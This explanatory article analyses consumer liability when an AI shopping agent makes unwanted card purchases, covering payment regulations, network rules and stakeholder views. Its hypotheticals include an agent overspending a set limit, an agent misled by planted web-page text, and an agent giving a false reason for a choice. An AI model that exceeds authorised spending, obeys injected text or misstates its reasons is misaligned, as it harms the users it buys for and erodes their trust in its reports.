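Suppose a thief gets into a user's ChatGPT account and tells the agent to buy a $900 camera and ship it to another address. With ChatGPT Wallet, the thief would also have to pass the security check, perhaps with a stolen phone and its PIN.

The thief had no authority and the user received no camera, so the charge meets both conditions for being unauthorized. Regulation Z limits the user's loss to $50, and Visa's policy should reduce it to zero. With a debit card, the user would need to report the theft promptly to be sure of Regulation E's lower caps, though Visa's policy would probably still protect them.

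The seller usually bears the cost of online card fraud. Card networks often move that cost to the issuer if the seller used an approved method of authenticating the cardholder. The launch coverage doesn't mention whether the wallet's fingerprint check qualifies as an approved method.

A purchase made by a family member is harder to judge than one made by a thief. If a teenager's fingerprint unlocks a parent's phone, the teenager's approval may look the same as the parent's. The parent may truthfully deny approving the camera, but if they have let the teenager shop this way before, the issuer can argue that the teenager had apparent authority.

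### The agent exceeds its instruction

Suppose OpenAI has introduced standing limits and a user allows purchases of up to $150, but a control fails and the agent spends $300. If the law treats the agent like a coworker who borrowed the user's card, the user owes the full $300.

Lawyers and banks differ on how certain that result is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled", with the user responsible after handing credentials to a third party, "human or AI". But *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, says the existing rules have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warns that banks may end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes.

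Part of the uncertainty comes from the word "person". CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits it to natural persons and organizations for Regulation E, and software is neither. Two ways of resolving this are both bad for the user:

- **The agent is a tool.** The user made the purchase with it, as they would with a browser, so nobody else used the card. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly when it treated Comet's user as the one accessing Amazon, though that case was about computer fraud law.
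- **The company is the person.** OpenAI is an organization, and the user gave it the means to pay. The rule about exceeding authority then applies to OpenAI as it would to a coworker.

Under the wallet's present rules, the agent has no payment token until the user approves a purchase. A user who is charged for something they never approved can therefore argue that they never gave anyone the means to buy it. This argument would be weaker with a standing spending limit, because the user would have given the agent continuing access.

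A limit on file with Visa could also help the cardholder. An issuer that can see a $150 decline threshold will struggle to argue that the agent appeared to have permission to spend $300. But the shop can't see the threshold and may reasonably believe the order is genuine. It is also unclear whether a limit on file counts as notice to the issuer, since the commentary describes notice that a person may no longer use the card at all.

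Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks, describes the authority test as "untested for AI agents" as of November 2026. Until a court rules, a user who finds such a charge should report it to the issuer promptly and remove the card from ChatGPT. Waiting to report it can weaken the user's case. In the 2004 decision, the court held that a company had given an employee apparent authority by repeatedly paying card statements that listed the employee's charges. A household that pays for its agent's unwanted purchases every month could face the same argument.

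Liability is much clearer when the seller charges more than the user approved. If the user approves $141.60 and the shop charges $161.60, the user can dispute the extra $20 without proving anything about the agent's authority.

### The agent buys the wrong item within its limits

Suppose the user wants over-ear headphones and the agent orders earbuds for $141.60, including tax and shipping. The total is below the limit, the user permitted the agent to buy headphones, and the shop sends exactly what the agent ordered. The user will therefore struggle to show that the charge was unauthorized or that the shop did anything wrong.

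In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert reposted on Mondaq, Goodwin notes that credit card users can dispute goods they haven't accepted, which leaves "more room" to back out of an agent's purchase. A user could try this by refusing the parcel. But the CFPB's example is a consumer who refuses goods because "they did not comply with the contract", and the earbuds match the order. State law determines what counts as acceptance, so a court might read the rule more generously, but a user shouldn't rely on that.

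The user's best remedy is usually the shop's return policy, so the loss depends on where the agent shopped. If the shop charges $8 to return the earbuds, the user pays $8 and has to mail them back. If the agent makes a similar mistake by booking a nonrefundable hotel room for the wrong weekend, the user could lose the full price.

The user may also have a claim against the company that runs the agent. Goodwin sees the "real risk" in disputes between users and these platforms. The launch coverage mentions no promise from OpenAI to refund purchases that its agents get wrong. A user who wanted OpenAI to refund $141.60 for earbuds would therefore have to rely on its terms or on general contract and consumer law, and few people would sue over that amount.

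### The user approves after someone misleads them

A user who approves a purchase for a false reason may have a strong claim or almost none, depending on who misled them.

If the seller is at fault, the user can usually rely on the ordinary dispute rules. If a fake shop never ships the headphones a user bought, that is a billing error under Regulation Z and a consumer dispute under Visa's rules. The user can still dispute the charge after approving it with a fingerprint, because they agreed to pay for headphones and received none. If the shop has disappeared, its bank may have to cover the refund.

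Poor quality is harder to dispute under federal law. Once the user accepts defective headphones, the problem is no longer a billing error. Regulation Z lets the cardholder raise it with the issuer as a claim against the seller, but only on these conditions:

- The user has tried in good faith to resolve the problem with the seller.
- The purchase cost more than $50.
- The sale took place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of their address, with exceptions such as a seller that the issuer controls.
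- The user still owes money for the purchase, since the claim can't exceed the unpaid amount when they first complain.

Where an online sale took place depends on state law, so the distance rule can be hard to apply. A user who pays their balance in full may have nothing left to withhold. Visa's category for defective goods has no distance rule, which makes it more useful for most online purchases.

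The user is in a much worse position if the seller is honest and someone else misled the agent. For example, the shop that sold the $149 headphones may not know that planted text led the agent to choose them. The user approved the item and the price and received working headphones, so they will have trouble meeting either condition for an unauthorized charge.

The commentary on Regulation Z might help the user, because it counts a transaction as unauthorized if a person "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, even without obtaining the card. The user could argue that whoever planted the text initiated the purchase. The issuer would reply that the user initiated it by approving the cart, and that the user got something of value. The issuer has the stronger argument when a person approved the exact purchase. The user would have a better case if the agent had bought the headphones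 under a standing limit, because no person would have approved that pair.

Regulation E gives debit card users less protection than Regulation Z gives credit card users. Regulation E's commentary covers transfers made by someone who obtained the card, or other means of access, through fraud or robbery, but it doesn't include Regulation Z's broader wording. It may not cover a purchase caused by someone who only planted text on a web page, because that person never obtained the card.

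If nobody planted anything and the agent gave a false reason, such as claiming that the $149 pair had the best reviews, the user has even weaker grounds for a dispute with the issuer. The user's complaint is against the company that runs the agent.

### How the approval record helps each side

The wallet's record of each approval can win a dispute for the user or for the seller.

| Disputed charge | What the record should show | Whom it helps |
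|---|---|---|
| $300 that the user never approved | No approval | The user |
| $161.60 for an order approved at $141.60 | The lower total | The user |
| Earbuds that the user approved without noticing | Earbuds at the price charged | The seller and the issuer |
| $149 headphones chosen because of planted text | Those headphones at $149 | The seller and the issuer |

The record could be stronger evidence than what issuers usually have. The CFPB suggests that when a cardholder denies making a purchase, issuers look at past spending, delivery addresses and where the cardholder normally shops. An agent may buy from a shop its user has never heard of and send the goods to the user's home, so past spending and usual shops become less reliable clues. The CFPB also mentions comparing signatures, and a fingerprint approval is similar but harder for a stranger to fake.

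The record helps banks and sellers when customers regret a purchase and falsely deny making it. An honest seller that lost $129 headphones to such a claim would have good reason to want the record. It would also discourage some false claims.

Honest users risk having an issuer reject their dispute because they approved the purchase. A user who approved a purchase but received a counterfeit still has a valid claim, because the approval record shows what they agreed to buy, not what arrived. Regulation Z requires issuers to conduct a reasonable investigation before rejecting a billing error claim, and checking only the approval wouldn't be enough for a complaint about delivery.

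If the record contains only the cart, it can show that the user approved earbuds but not that they had asked for over-ear headphones. If it also contained the original request, it would show the agent's mistake. The user would still have trouble recovering the money from the shop, which did nothing wrong, but would have a much better case against OpenAI.

It also matters who can see the record, because OpenAI creates it and may be the company at fault. The launch coverage doesn't establish whether users can download their records, how long OpenAI keeps them, or whether issuers and sellers receive copies. Users should be entitled to the full record, so that getting it doesn't depend on OpenAI's discretion.

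Standing limits would make precise instructions more valuable. A user who permits "wireless over-ear headphones under $150 by Sunday" has clearly not permitted earbuds, while one who permits "electronics under $150" has permitted almost anything the agent buys at an electronics shop. The vague instruction is more convenient, but it gives the seller and the issuer a stronger defense when the user objects.

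### What consumer groups, banks and retailers want

Consumer advocates want to keep existing protections for agents. In its August letter to the Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) writes that "consumer protection law plainly applies regardless of whether a company uses AI". It opposes exemptions for the industry because it expects them to "dangerously shift the cost of misconduct" from companies to the people they hurt. It also asks the committee to monitor how the law applies to agents.

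That is a good argument against weakening the rules, but the user may still have to pay for the earbuds even if the existing law applies in full.

The Consumer Bankers Association warns in a white paper that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make". Banks benefit from that reading of the law, but they also expect customers to ask them for help and compensation when something goes wrong. The association also worries that agents could steer payments to newer systems, such as stablecoins, that lack the card networks' protections. Banks earn fees from card payments, so this warning serves their interests, though the difference in protection could be real.

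The association suggests private network rules that would bind agent developers as well as merchants and banks. It does not ask for immediate regulation. In January it reported that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents. In November Chargeflow still found no CFPB rule or guidance, although the UK Treasury had consulted on the subject.

Retailers have been clearer about which agents they will serve than about who should pay for mistakes. United gives unintended purchases as one reason for its ban, which avoids the cost by refusing the sale. A seller that fills an order correctly can fairly object to paying for a misunderstanding between a customer and their agent, but it has less reason to if its own page misled the agent.

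The company that runs the agent is often in the best position to prevent these mistakes, since it can improve the agent and the approval screen. Making it pay for them would give it a reason to make those improvements. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases for now, so it has no transaction revenue to fund refunds. A 4% fee like the one in Instant Checkout would cover a full refund on one purchase in 25. Most mistakes would cost less than a full refund because the item could be returned, but some users would blame the agent when they had only changed their minds. A record of the original request would help OpenAI tell the two apart.

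Visa could start with a network rule guaranteeing users a refund for any charge above the decline threshold they filed, and recover the money from whichever company let the charge through. This is the easier case because Visa would only have to compare the charge with the threshold, not judge what the user wanted. Federal law would allow such a rule. According to the eCFR, an agreement can reduce a debit card user's liability below the legal caps, and Regulation Z has the same provision for credit cards. The user would still have to pay for the earbuds unless OpenAI chose to cover its agents' mistakes as well.
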